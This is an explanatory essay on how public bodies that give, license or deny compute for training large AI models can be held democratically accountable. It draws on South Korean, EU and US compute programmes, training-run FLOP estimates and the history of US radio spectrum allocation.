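# Democratic accountability of public bodies that decide who may train large AI models

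## What it means to hold a compute gatekeeper to account

A large AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, gets its abilities from training, in which computers process vast amounts of text or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The processing power this takes is called compute, and it comes mostly from specialised chips (GPUs). A compute gatekeeper is a public body whose decisions give, permit or deny the compute for training a large model. For instance, South Korea's government awards state-funded compute to developers through a contest, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. There are also proposals to require developers to get a licence before a very large training run. Few of the officials who make such decisions are elected. Democratic accountability concerns how they answer for those decisions to people who can question them,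 and through those people to the voters.

### Why chips give power over models

Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the one a government can most easily withhold. Once someone publishes a dataset or algorithm, anyone can copy it with little effort. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip is a physical object, so one user's computation displaces another's, and whoever holds the chip can shut everyone else out. Chips are also easy to count, and their supply chain is narrow. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplied.

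The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In a cost estimate, Sastry and colleagues assume that Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at 990 trillion operations a second and manages about 30% of that in practice, or roughly 3 × 10^14. On those assumptions, the Grok 4 run needs about 1.7 × 10^12 chip-seconds, which is some 195,000 H100s working for 100 days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, so an applicant who receives enough chips for one run and none for the trials before it may still end up without a good model.

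Few organisations can use chips on that scale. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers that Epoch AI tracked, had about 615,000. Supply is tight even for companies of this size. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of a GPU had risen about 30% by May 2026. In October, Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026) described bitter rivals forming alliances and executives personally stepping in to secure supplies.

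Scarce compute gives a public body power over developers, but that power is limited. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the five largest developers together used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. A public body's refusal ends a project only if the applicant cannot rent chips from someone else. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability each year. Gatekeeping therefore has the most effect on the most capable models of the moment, and its control over any fixed level of ability weakens over time.

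### Giving, permitting and denying

What a refusal does to a developer depends on which power the body holds.

A body that allocates compute awards publicly funded chips to some applicants and not others, as the US National AI Research Resource does for researchers. A refused applicant can still legally train on chips from elsewhere, but that freedom may be of very little use to a university or young company that cannot outbid the large laboratories.

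Under a training licence, the law forbids any training run above a compute threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, until the public body approves it. A refusal binds even a company that owns a million chips. A duty to report is much weaker. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to tell the government about runs above 10^26 FLOP but did not require them to wait for approval.

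Denial can target chips, as when export controls keep advanced ones out of particular countries, or finished models, as when a public body blocks a developer from offering one. The US release review, in which officials examine a finished model before users get it, is a related measure, though it does not itself decide who may train. Denial complicates accountability because it often affects people who never applied for anything. There may be no application file and no applicant who is owed a refusal letter, and some of those affected live abroad.

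In practice, the powers to allocate compute, license training and enforce rules overlap. Sastry and colleagues point out that withholding compute from developers who break the rules uses allocation as enforcement. A grant with safety conditions works much like a licence for developers who cannot train without the grant.

### A refusal, step by step

People use "accountability" for almost any virtue in government, from honesty to low costs. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, defines it much more narrowly, which makes it possible to check whether the term applies. In this sense, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

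Suppose a country sets up a National Compute Office with 10,000 H100s to award. A group of hospitals asks for 2,000 of them for six months to train a medical language model. On the assumptions above, that allows a run of about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The office refuses. The actor is the office, and the forum is a tribunal that hears appeals from refused applicants. The office has to explain its refusal, and it says that the hospitals employ nobody who has managed a training run of this size. The tribunal asks why a company with an equally inexperienced team got its chips. It hears no good answer and judges that the office waived a requirement for one applicant and enforced it against another. The consequence is that the tribunal annuls the refusal and the office must decide again.

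The relationship fails if any part is missing. If the office may ignore the tribunal's letters, it has no obligation to explain itself. If the tribunal can only record its displeasure and nobody ever acts on it, the office faces no consequences. For Bovens, however, consequences need only be possible, so a tribunal that upholds every refusal it examines can still be holding the office to account. Bovens also prefers "consequences" to "sanctions", because an ombudsman, an official who investigates citizens' complaints, often cannot punish anybody but still obtains redress, and a forum may reward an actor as well as fault it. Consequences may also come through others, as when an auditor criticises the office, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the office.

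Lindberg complains that this vocabulary gives an old idea a new name and blurs the difference between accountability and other limits on an actor's freedom. The first complaint is fair, since explaining, judging and punishing are old practices. The second is harder to accept for a body like the compute office, because Bovens separates accountability from control quite sharply. A minister who telephones the office and orders it to fund the hospitals is controlling it, but is not holding it to account, because the office has not explained its conduct to anyone.

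The questions an agency faces depend on the forum it answers to. If a parliamentary committee took up the hospitals' case, it would probably care less about the inconsistent treatment of two teams than about why so few chips go to medicine, and it could seek a change in the law or the budget without doing anything for these hospitals. Because each forum has its own idea of good conduct, the same decision can satisfy an agency's auditors and anger its legislature. Bovens, who lists professional peers, auditors and interest groups as further forums, calls this the problem of many eyes.

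The forum also faces the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who should answer for it. Outside reviewers may have scored the hospitals' application, a panel may have ranked it, a board may have approved the ranking, and the person who wrote the experience requirement may have left the year before. Bovens describes four responses. A forum can hold the organisation responsible, which suits a tribunal that only wants to undo the decision. It can call in the person at the top, as parliaments do with ministers. It can treat every member of a small board as answerable for the whole decision. Or it can trace each official's contribution, which is the fairest method but the most laborious.

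### Publishing, consulting and being right

Transparency and participation are easily mistaken for accountability. A compute office that puts every application, score and award on its website is transparent. A forum can do little without that information, but publishing it doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions. The office might also spend a year consulting hospitals, universities and companies before it writes its criteria. Bovens classes such consultation as participation because it feeds views into a decision the office has yet to make, whereas accountability looks back at one it has already made. A hospital could attend every consultation meeting and still have nowhere to take a complaint if the office refused its application.

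Accountability is also different from making the correct decision. If the hospitals' plan was hopeless, an office that answers to nobody reached the correct result, while an office that answers to a tribunal, an auditor and a parliament can still award a thousand chips to a project that fails. Part of the case for accountability is that it brings errors to light. Bovens describes a learning purpose, in which regular feedback and the prospect of criticism push officials to reconsider how they work. But this is a tendency over many decisions, so it cannot settle whether the hospitals deserved their chips.

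### Why politicians hand the decision over

A delegated agency is a separate body to which elected politicians have given a defined public power, such as making awards that a minister could otherwise sign in person. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, study bodies that have their own public authority but are neither elected by voters nor directly managed by elected officials. A ministry department that runs a contest for awards does not fit this description, because the minister remains in charge of the department.

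Four reasons are commonly given for delegating, and all of them fit compute. The first is expertise, because few legislators can judge whether a team is able to keep 2,000 chips busy for six months. The second is workload, since a legislature can set general terms and leave hundreds of applications to people who do nothing else. The third, which matters most for independence, is credible commitment. A government may sincerely promise to award compute on merit, but applicants know that it will be under pressure to favour its friends and that the next government may see things differently. Giving the decision to a body that politicians cannot easily overrule makes the promise believable. The fourth is avoiding blame, since refusals make enemies and a politician who has delegated them can blame the agency.

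This last motive conflicts with the others once something goes wrong. Politicians who set up an agency to escape blame for its refusals have little desire to investigate them closely, since that would bring the blame back. Thatcher and Stone Sweet also warn against reading too much into such lists. A need for expertise does not explain why a country chose an independent board over a ministry unit or a court, but local history often does.

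Delegation creates what political scientists call the principal–agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent, who usually knows more about the work and wants slightly different things. For example, a legislature may want compute spread among universities, while the office's staff lean towards the strongest company because they would like to be able to point to one famous model. This can happen without corruption. The difference between what the principal wanted and what the agent delivers is called the agency loss.

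Principals can write tighter rules in advance or supervise more closely afterwards, but both reduce the benefit of delegating, because experts are less useful when they cannot exercise judgement. Thatcher and Stone Sweet define an agent's zone of discretion as the powers the principal has delegated, minus the instruments the principal keeps for shaping or reversing the results. An agency's discretion can therefore grow even when its powers stay the same. For example, a compute office gains discretion if parliament removes the minister's right to overturn its awards.

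### Protection from politicians, and from voters

In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to officials and agencies. Accountability runs the other way, from the agency back to the voter. Independence, meaning protection of the agency's decision-makers from direction or dismissal by politicians, deliberately weakens the link between politicians and the agency. For a compute gatekeeper, this means the office can refuse a minister who intervenes because the hospitals it turned down are in a marginal constituency. It can also refuse a minister whose new government has just won an election on a promise to move public compute from commercial chatbots to medicine.

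No arrangement satisfies everybody because, on Bovens's account, accountability has purposes that can conflict. From a democratic point of view, it should let elected representatives find out what officials are doing and change it. From a constitutional point of view, it should prevent abuse of power, including by elected politicians. Strong courts serve the constitutional purpose well, but they may frustrate the democratic one when judges strike down what a majority wanted. Bovens observed that courts, the ombudsman and anti-fraud investigators increasingly watched over the EU's independent agencies, while the agencies' links to elected bodies remained very indirect. A compute office could easily end up in the same position, making only lawful decisions that voters have no way to influence.

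The stakes are higher than for most agencies because, as Sastry and colleagues write, whoever controls compute can control "which AI systems are built, when, and by whom". They warn that central authority over compute could entrench inequality or help to suppress dissent, and that powerful companies may try to use it for their own ends, which is one form of capture. An agency's independence protects against a government that would misuse this authority, but it protects less against the agency coming to share its applicants' outlook.

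Unelected bodies are now the subject of open political dispute. In *Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, Voigt reports the criticism that they promote technocracy at democracy's expense, and some political scientists' argument that they strengthen populists. Voigt answers that such bodies differ too much for a single verdict. Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022), in *Reversing delegation?*, examine the politicisation of these bodies and the withdrawal of their powers. A legislature that created a compute office by ordinary statute can abolish it the same way, so the office's independence lasts only as long as enough politicians tolerate it.

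Distinguishing accountability from control removes part of the conflict. A rule can bar ministers from directing the office on a particular application and still allow parliament to require an explanation afterwards. But the explanation matters only if consequences may follow, and officials anticipate those consequences. If parliament can dismiss the head of the office over an unpopular refusal, the head will consider that risk when deciding the next application, even without a minister's instruction. One way to reduce this pressure is to apply the consequences to the decision, by annulling it or sending it back, and to reserve dismissal for misconduct. Voters who object to the overall pattern of awards rather than to a single decision need another remedy, normally a change to the mandate, the law that states what the office may decide and for what purpose.

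## Measuring how much a public body decides

How much accountability a body that allocates compute needs depends on how much it decides. If a university can make up for a refusal by renting chips for a few thousand dollars, a public list of awards and a yearly audit are probably enough. If a refusal ends a country's only serious attempt to train a large model, someone should be able to review the decision before the chips go to another team. To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask what share of the usable compute the body controls, whether a refused applicant has an alternative, how large a model the applicant could train with an award, and whether anyone can still reverse a refusal.

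### Share, alternatives, size and reversal

A public body's share of compute depends on which chips one counts. TechRepublic's *South Korea's AI Push Leans on Nvidia Infrastructure* (2026) describes plans by South Korea's government and large companies to add more than 260,000 Nvidia GPUs, with more than 50,000 of them for government-backed projects. That makes the state's share a little under a fifth. But much of the rest is for companies that may not rent GPUs to outside developers. NVIDIA (2025) announced 50,000 for the carmaker Hyundai and more than 60,000 for the internet company Naver.

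A better measure counts only the compute that a particular applicant could get. If A is the size of the award and B is what the applicant could rent or borrow elsewhere over the same period, the body controls A / (A + B) of that applicant's compute. Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people, lost its place in South Korea's contest in August 2026. Each team still in the contest gets about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for six months, worth about 40 billion won, or $30 million. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the money Motif has raised at $17 million, which could rent about 570 B200s at the same price if Motif spent all of it. The government controlled 1,000 / 1,570, or about 64%, of the compute within Motif's reach. Naver also lost its place, but it has 60,000 GPUs of its own, so by the same calculation the government controlled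 less than 2% of the compute within its reach.

The formula is crude, and Motif's real dependence was probably higher than 64%. Motif also has to pay its staff, and 570 chips scattered over several data centres are much less useful for one training run than 570 wired together.

A company denied public chips may also find it harder to raise the money to replace them, because investors may read the refusal as a judgement on the company. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that Ryu Je-myung, South Korea's second vice minister of science, acknowledged in October that the contest had created a stigma for the companies it eliminated.

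A refusal is less final when a team can apply to other public funders. Davies and Vipra (2024), in *Mapping global approaches to public compute*, note that the EU body that allocates supercomputer time controls only about half of it, while member states control the rest. A team that fails in the EU's contest can therefore apply to its own government. It might also apply to a neighbour's, such as Germany's, which has a contest to create up to three European frontier laboratories over 24 months (The Next Web, *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*, 2026). Motif also joined a bid by the telecoms company KT for a different government programme, "AI for All", and KT's consortium is one of three winners that will receive 512 B200s (Telecompaper, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortia selected for national 'AI for All' project*). Those chips are for building a public AI service, however, so they only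 partly replace an award for training a new model.

The effect of a refusal also depends on the form of the support. Davies and Vipra describe vouchers from Chinese cities that cover 40–50% of a developer's compute costs. A developer without a voucher pays 1.7 to 2 times as much as a rival that has one. This is a serious handicap, but the developer can still get chips. A refusal is more serious where the state hands out the chips itself and the applicant has no other supplier.

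The size of a body's awards determines what kind of power it has. Most of the researchers and start-ups that Davies and Vipra discuss need small clusters of GPUs for development work, and even a modest amount can transform what they do. A body that serves them may decide whether hundreds of laboratories can work on AI at all, yet have almost no influence over which large models get built. It could reasonably answer to scientific peers and an auditor. A legislature has more reason to examine a decision to give thousands of chips to a single team.

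Whether a refusal can be reversed depends on time as much as on legal rights, because computing time can't be stored for later. In the EU, companies that want a large amount of compute can apply twice a month, with approval promised within ten working days of each cut-off date, according to the copy of the call in Granted's *Large Scale Access to AI factories*, an entry in a grants database. A refused company can therefore fix its proposal and try again within weeks. But the call also listed two of the main machines, MareNostrum and LUMI-G, as closed to new awards because of high demand, and a successful second application doesn't help much if the machine is full.

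South Korea's contest runs in stages of about six months, and a company that misses one stage can't simply apply for the next. Ahn (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, quotes Ryu explaining that the ministry would hear any objections to the August results and then go straight to the next stage. After the first round, the ministry disqualified Naver for using components from a Chinese model, and it would not reinstate the company when Naver said it could replace them.

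Yet the government had spare chips. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* reports that only 51.8% of 10,104 government GPUs were in use in September. That left about 4,900 idle, nearly five times what one team receives. The original plan was to reassign idle chips to other users, according to *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026) in the OECD's policy database. A chip shortage therefore probably doesn't explain why the ministry stuck to the rules of its contest, though it may have had other good reasons.

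### How large a model one South Korean award can train

The Ministry of Science and ICT started the contest in 2025 with five teams, and periodically evaluates them and drops some. Three remain: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. The teams used to receive different GPU awards. *'국가대표 AI' 3파전 돌입…정예팀에 B200 3천장 푼다* (Han, 2026) reports that during preparation for the second evaluation, LG had 512 B200s, Upstage had 512 of the older H100s, and Motif, which joined late, had 768 B200s. SK Telecom had none from the government because it was renting GPUs to the state.

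For the third stage, the government gives each team the same amount, which appears to be 1,000 chips, since Han puts the total at about 3,000. The budget is consistent with this. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*, reports 40 billion won for each team, and a ministry official told reporters that this was roughly the cost of leasing one team's GPUs for six months.

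A B200 has a peak speed of roughly 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Real training runs reach only part of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At an assumed 35% of the peak, six months of use gives:

1,000 chips × 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.35 × 15.8 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

A team that trains a model on 1,000 chips for six months would use about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It is about an eighth of 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked executive order, which the team would need four years to reach at the same rate.

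The result is close enough to the EU threshold of 10^25 that small changes in the assumptions can move it below. With the 30% that Sastry and colleagues assumed for H100s, the total falls to about 1.06 × 10^25, and below 28% it drops under the threshold. The estimate also assumes that the team puts all its chip time into one run. If more than about a fifth of that time goes to experiments and failed attempts, the final model falls below 10^25 even at 35%. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, so a final run of 5 or 6 × 10^24 seems more likely than one of 1.2 × 10^25.

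Private runs are far larger. Epoch AI estimates that the Grok 4 run used about 40 times the compute of a whole South Korean award. Developers seldom publish the size of their runs, so for 2026 it is easier to compare how many chips they hold. By peak speed, 1,000 B200s equal about 2,270 H100s. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had about 270 times that capacity and OpenAI about 750 times. These companies also use their chips to serve customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in training compute, but the gap is still large.

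The Korean government decided that awards on this scale were too small for its original aim. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the contest aimed for about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, and that officials have since acknowledged that rapid progress abroad has changed the competition.

Such awards can still produce strong models. Motif trained Motif 3 on 768 B200s, which could supply at most about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in six months. Kan and colleagues considered it the best open model from outside China in September 2026, and they estimate that all the compute for it, including experiments, cost about $15 million. A FLOP count is therefore a fair guide to whether an award can supply enough compute for a run like Grok 4's, but a poor guide to how much a capable small team can do with it. A few hundred chips,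 used by such a team, may be enough for a government that wants a good model its own institutions can run and modify.

### Public compute programmes in 2026

The EU's programme has the most GPUs of those covered here. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body established in 2018, buys supercomputers together with European governments. Its *AI Factories Update* (2026) counted 30,324 GPUs in operation in January, with 27,104 more coming. The European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members sit on EuroHPC's governing board. Companies of every size can use its AI Factories, which combine AI supercomputers with technical support. Small firms and start-ups get free time, while other companies pay commercial rates.

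EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers small firms up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months, with approval in four working days. EuroHPC's Large Scale awards are larger and last up to a year. On MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona with H100s, the formal limit for one proposal is 4,644,864 GPU hours, but a monthly cap of 339,000 hours limits a proposal to about 4.1 million over a year. That equals about 460 H100s running all year, or 5 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% of peak speed.

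The largest EU award came through a separate contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced that one winner would receive up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. If every GPU matched an H100, 2.5% would be about 760 chips of the January stock, or about 1,440 once the new machines arrive, which would provide between 0.8 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP over the year. The true total is probably lower because some of EuroHPC's GPUs are older and slower. The EU's largest award is therefore about as large as a South Korean one, although it lasts twice as long.

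In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a pilot that pools government supercomputers with chips and cloud credits from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, estimate its total capacity at about 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 5,000 H100s. Even if NAIRR gave every chip to one project for a year, that project would get about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or a ninth of the compute used to train Grok 4. In practice many projects share the pool, and Nagar and Eaves think it is too small even for the country's researchers.

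The other three programmes offer different kinds of support. The UK's AI Research Resource gives academics time on public supercomputers based on the merit of their research. The IndiaAI Mission offers companies, universities and start-ups subsidised GPUs through a cloud marketplace. Japan's GENIAC, which the economy ministry and its funding agency NEDO launched in 2024, helps Japanese developers of large models pay for compute. The table adds South Korea for comparison, and a dash marks a cell with no entry.

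| Programme | Capacity | Who can apply | Who decides | Largest award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: EuroHPC AI Factories | 30,324 GPUs in January 2026, with 27,104 more coming | Companies, with free time for small firms and start-ups; a separate route for researchers and public bodies | Peer review for large requests; the Commission for the Grand Challenge | Up to 2.5% of capacity for a year, roughly 0.8–1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
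| South Korea: government GPU pool | About 10,000 GPUs, with 6,376 more planned | Universities, research institutes and companies | Ministry of Science and ICT | About 1,000 B200s for six months, roughly 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| US: NAIRR pilot | About 5,000 H100 equivalents in 2025 | Researchers, educators, students, non-profits and some small businesses | Merit review | — |
| UK: AI Research Resource | — | Academic researchers and selected industry partners | Research-merit review | — |
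| India: IndiaAI Mission | — | Companies, start-ups and universities | Government, through subsidies and a marketplace | — |
| Japan: GENIAC | — | Developers of large models in Japan | Economy ministry and NEDO | — |

The eligibility column matters as much as the capacity column, because a rule about who may apply can exclude people before anyone reads an application. According to the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca, Grand Challenge projects had to be led by a private company, and applicants had to be under EU control and have a record of developing models with at least 100 billion parameters. In June the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn had already built a model with 355 billion parameters (heise online, *400 Billion Parameter Model*). The conditions make sense if the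 aim is to avoid wasting a year of supercomputer time, but they also mean that the EU's largest award could only go to a team that had already trained a large model without it.

Smaller awards have gone to less established companies. In a 2024 EU challenge, four start-ups shared 8 million GPU hours, according to LUMI, the Finnish supercomputer. About 96% of the 94 proposals failed.

### When an allocator is a gatekeeper

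A body that allocates resources can determine whether one company is able to train a model while being only a minor funder of another, unlike a body that licenses chip exports or training runs.

Naver, LG and SK Telecom belong in the second group, at least for models of the size the South Korean contest has produced so far. SK Telecom took part without any government chips until August. A refusal may embarrass these companies, but they can pay for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Domyn is similar because it was building large models before it won. For companies like these, the main public question is whether the money is well spent, which ordinary audits of the programme can check.

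Motif is in the first group because it depended on the state for most of the compute it could hope to get, the award was large enough to train a model of national importance, and no equivalent programme was open when it lost its place. Even so, the ministry's refusal did not settle whether Motif could train models. Kan and colleagues expect that it may have to leave South Korea to find capital and compute. If it does, the refusal will have determined where the company's next model is built, and perhaps who owns it. A body with this much power over an applicant should explain its refusals and hear objections while it still has chips to allocate.

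NAIRR falls somewhere between. It cannot provide enough compute to decide which frontier models exist, but it may decide whether an academic without money for cloud computing can do a research project at all. US researchers can also apply to other public schemes, though, such as the Department of Energy's INCITE programme, which allocates time on government supercomputers.

These judgements need revising whenever the budget changes. South Korea plans to start a separate frontier programme in March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment that includes 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs. Even if each GPU were no faster than a B200, running them all for a year at 35% of peak speed would provide 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 20 times the compute in one of the present awards and half of what was used to train Grok 4. According to Nam, the companies in the current contest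 told the ministry that they would need an approach like this to compete at the frontier. If they are right, large companies that could manage without the ministry today will need its approval to compete there.

Smaller developers may find it even harder to join the programme. Participating companies will have to match the government's investment with private money, which a start-up that has raised $17 million could hardly do alone. The ministry is considering a single jointly owned company for the whole programme. If it does so, a developer it leaves out will have no other team to join, and most of the compute for training a South Korean frontier model will already be committed.

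## Choosing between case-by-case decisions, fixed rules and no gate

South Korea's ministry chooses its finalists by judgement and may have to defend each decision. A government can also allocate compute, or permission to train, in ways that leave officials much less to decide. An official who only checks a number against a published limit has little to explain beyond the arithmetic. But someone had to choose that limit, and someone still loses out when the method gives a bad result.

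### Five designs

Suppose the National Compute Office has its 10,000 H100s to award, and the hospitals again want 2,000 of them.

Under a **discretionary award**, officials weigh each application and choose. If they wrongly refuse the hospitals, the hospitals lose out. If they fund a hopeless project, they waste taxpayers' money and chips that other applicants would have used better. A tribunal can check whether the office gave reasons, treated similar applicants alike and kept out people with a conflict of interest, but it can't easily check the judgement itself, because nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have achieved.

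Under a **published rule**, anyone who meets a stated condition passes. For example, the office might accept every team that has completed a training run of at least 10^23 FLOP. An auditor can check each decision in minutes. Errors come from the rule and affect applicants whose ability it doesn't reflect. A hospital group that has just hired excellent engineers but hasn't completed a run of its own would be rejected, and its complaint would be against the people who wrote the rule.

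A rule also can't ration chips by itself. If 40 teams pass and each wants 2,000 chips, the office needs 80,000. If it has fewer, it must tighten the rule, shrink the awards or choose among the teams some other way. A training licence doesn't have this problem, because permission for one safe run doesn't use up permission for another.

In an auction, the chips go to the highest bidders. A bidder who overestimates its model loses its own money, provided that it pays. An auditor can check the bids, the payments and each bidder's right to take part. But the hospitals will be outbid if they are poor, however valuable their project, so an auction of public compute would largely reproduce the rental market that many applicants came to the office to avoid.

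In a **lottery**, the office draws winners from the applicants who qualify. With 40 applicants and five awards of 2,000 chips, each has a one-in-eight chance. Officials can favour a friend only by bending the entry conditions or rigging the draw, and an auditor can check for both. An unlucky draw harms the better projects that lose and the people who would have benefited from them. Losing applicants get no reasons, because chance decided the result.

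With **no prior gate**, developers need no permission to train a model, and the law relies on disclosure beforehand and liability afterwards. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes one such bill, California's SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in September 2024. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or over $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages from developers who failed to meet these duties.

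Under such a law, the people injured by an error bear the loss first, and the developer compensates them later if a court finds it at fault and it has enough money. But the court can compare the developer's conduct with the plan the developer wrote, and it knows what happened, which no official could have known in advance. This design works only for permission to train, because a government that gives away chips has to choose the recipients somehow.

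### How the United States gave out radio spectrum

Radio spectrum is useful evidence because transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so somebody has to decide who may use each frequency. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses private users, and it has used three of these designs over the years.

Comparative hearings became the main method of assigning radio licences under the Radio Act of 1927. Rival applicants argued before the regulator that granting them the licence would best serve the public interest. *Where Do We Go From Here?* (Bazelon, Beider and Moore, 1997), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, explains that this standard was imprecise and gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) no way to choose between applicants with equally good claims. *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (2001), by the FCC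 officials Kwerel and Strack, adds that hearings were open to charges of bias and to political pressure. Applicants also spent heavily on lawyers and engineers, which improved their own chances but did little for anyone else.

In 1982 Congress authorised the FCC to award licences by lottery. This removed the argument over merit but strongly encouraged people to apply. Kwerel and Williams write in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum* that an FCC application cost nothing until 1987, and that "application mills" sold standard forms at a modest price. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular telephone licences, and shelves broke at its processing centre in Gettysburg. The FCC held the last cellular lottery more than six years after choosing that method. Some winners made tens of millions of dollars by luck, and companies that wanted to run a telephone network then had to buy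 the licences from them.

In 1993 Congress let the FCC hold auctions, and the first took place in July 1994. The average times in the table come from the FCC's report to Congress, as cited in RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. The other figures come from Bazelon and colleagues.

| | Hearings | Lotteries | Auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from application to licence | 720 days | 412 days | 233 days |
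| Example of demand | — | Over 5,000 applications for 30 cellular licences | 30 applicants for 99 mobile-service licences |
| Price of the licence itself | Nothing | Nothing | $7.7 billion for those 99 licences |

*Telecommunications* (2005), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the FCC's hearings took over 18 months on average and its auctions under a year. Of 17 experts whom GAO asked for the most efficient method, 11 chose auctions and none chose hearings or lotteries. The comparison was not controlled, since the FCC used the methods for different licences in different decades, and it had an interest in showing that its auctions worked.

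Kwerel and Williams cite an estimate that the regulatory delay in starting cellular service cost the US economy more than $86 billion. That figure covers the whole delay, so only part of it can be due to the method of choosing licensees.

The auctions went wrong mainly where Congress had goals other than the highest price. The 1993 law required the FCC to give small businesses a chance, so the agency reserved one set of licences for them and let winners pay over ten years, with only interest due for the first six. Bids reached $10.2 billion. Two winners defaulted immediately, and the second-largest, Pocket Communications, sought bankruptcy protection while owing the government $1.3 billion. Because the government had lent the money, it shared losses that in principle fall on the bidder in an auction.

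This also makes it hard to say how much the auctions raised. Kwerel and Strack report over $32 billion from 32 auctions by early 2001, while GAO reports just over $14.5 billion from 59 auctions by late 2005. Unpaid bids probably account for much of the difference.

A later dispute lasted more than a decade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum* (2025), two companies claimed a 25% discount for very small businesses in an auction that closed in January 2015. The FCC found that the satellite-television company DISH had supplied about 98% of their winning bids, and it refused them about $3.3 billion in discounts. They paid for some 500 licences and defaulted on 197, including a New York licence for which they had bid $1.3 billion. The litigation ran until 2023, by which time the FCC's authority to hold auctions had lapsed. A new auction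 of 200 licences did not end until June 2026, with bids of $3.57 billion, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). The dispute arose because deciding who counted as small, unlike comparing bids, required judgement.

Spectrum licensing is an imperfect guide to allocating compute. Kwerel and Williams argue that how licences are first assigned has little effect on who ends up with them, because owners can resell them. But an award of chip time expires within months, and a public programme that gives chips to a hospital has good reason to forbid resale. Without resale, the market can't correct a bad first choice, so the method of assignment matters more for compute than it did for telephone licences.

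Congress also exempted public safety radio and non-commercial educational broadcasting from auctions, and compute for medical or university research has a similar claim to exemption. The evidence on how auctions affect small applicants is unclear. Eight of GAO's experts thought auctions increased the entry of new firms, eight thought they reduced it and three saw no effect. Some people in the industry told GAO that large companies had tended to dominate the hearings as well.

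All of this concerns allocating something scarce. Giving a spectrum licence to the wrong applicant usually means worse or later telephone service, which can be fixed. Deciding whether a training run is too dangerous to start is a different problem, and winning an auction or a lottery is not evidence that a run is safe.

### The case against a gate

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, objects to giving any agency the power to decide when a model is safe enough. It compares this power to that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve medicines before companies can sell them. Cato expects officials to fall under the influence of the companies they vet, to punish companies that are out of political favour and to leave the law unclear. It considers retaliation a particular risk with AI because models can produce expressive content, so a government could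 use its approval power to put pressure on speech.

Cato's main example is from 2026, after a White House order had set up officially voluntary evaluations of frontier models. The government then used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic shut them down because it had no simpler way to keep foreign nationals out. Cato calls the result a "licensing system in disguise", with no public standard for what makes a model dangerous and no clear way to challenge a decision. The case concerns finished models, but the objection also applies to training, because a developer that needs permission to train is exposed to retaliation earlier, before it has a model that could prove its critics wrong.

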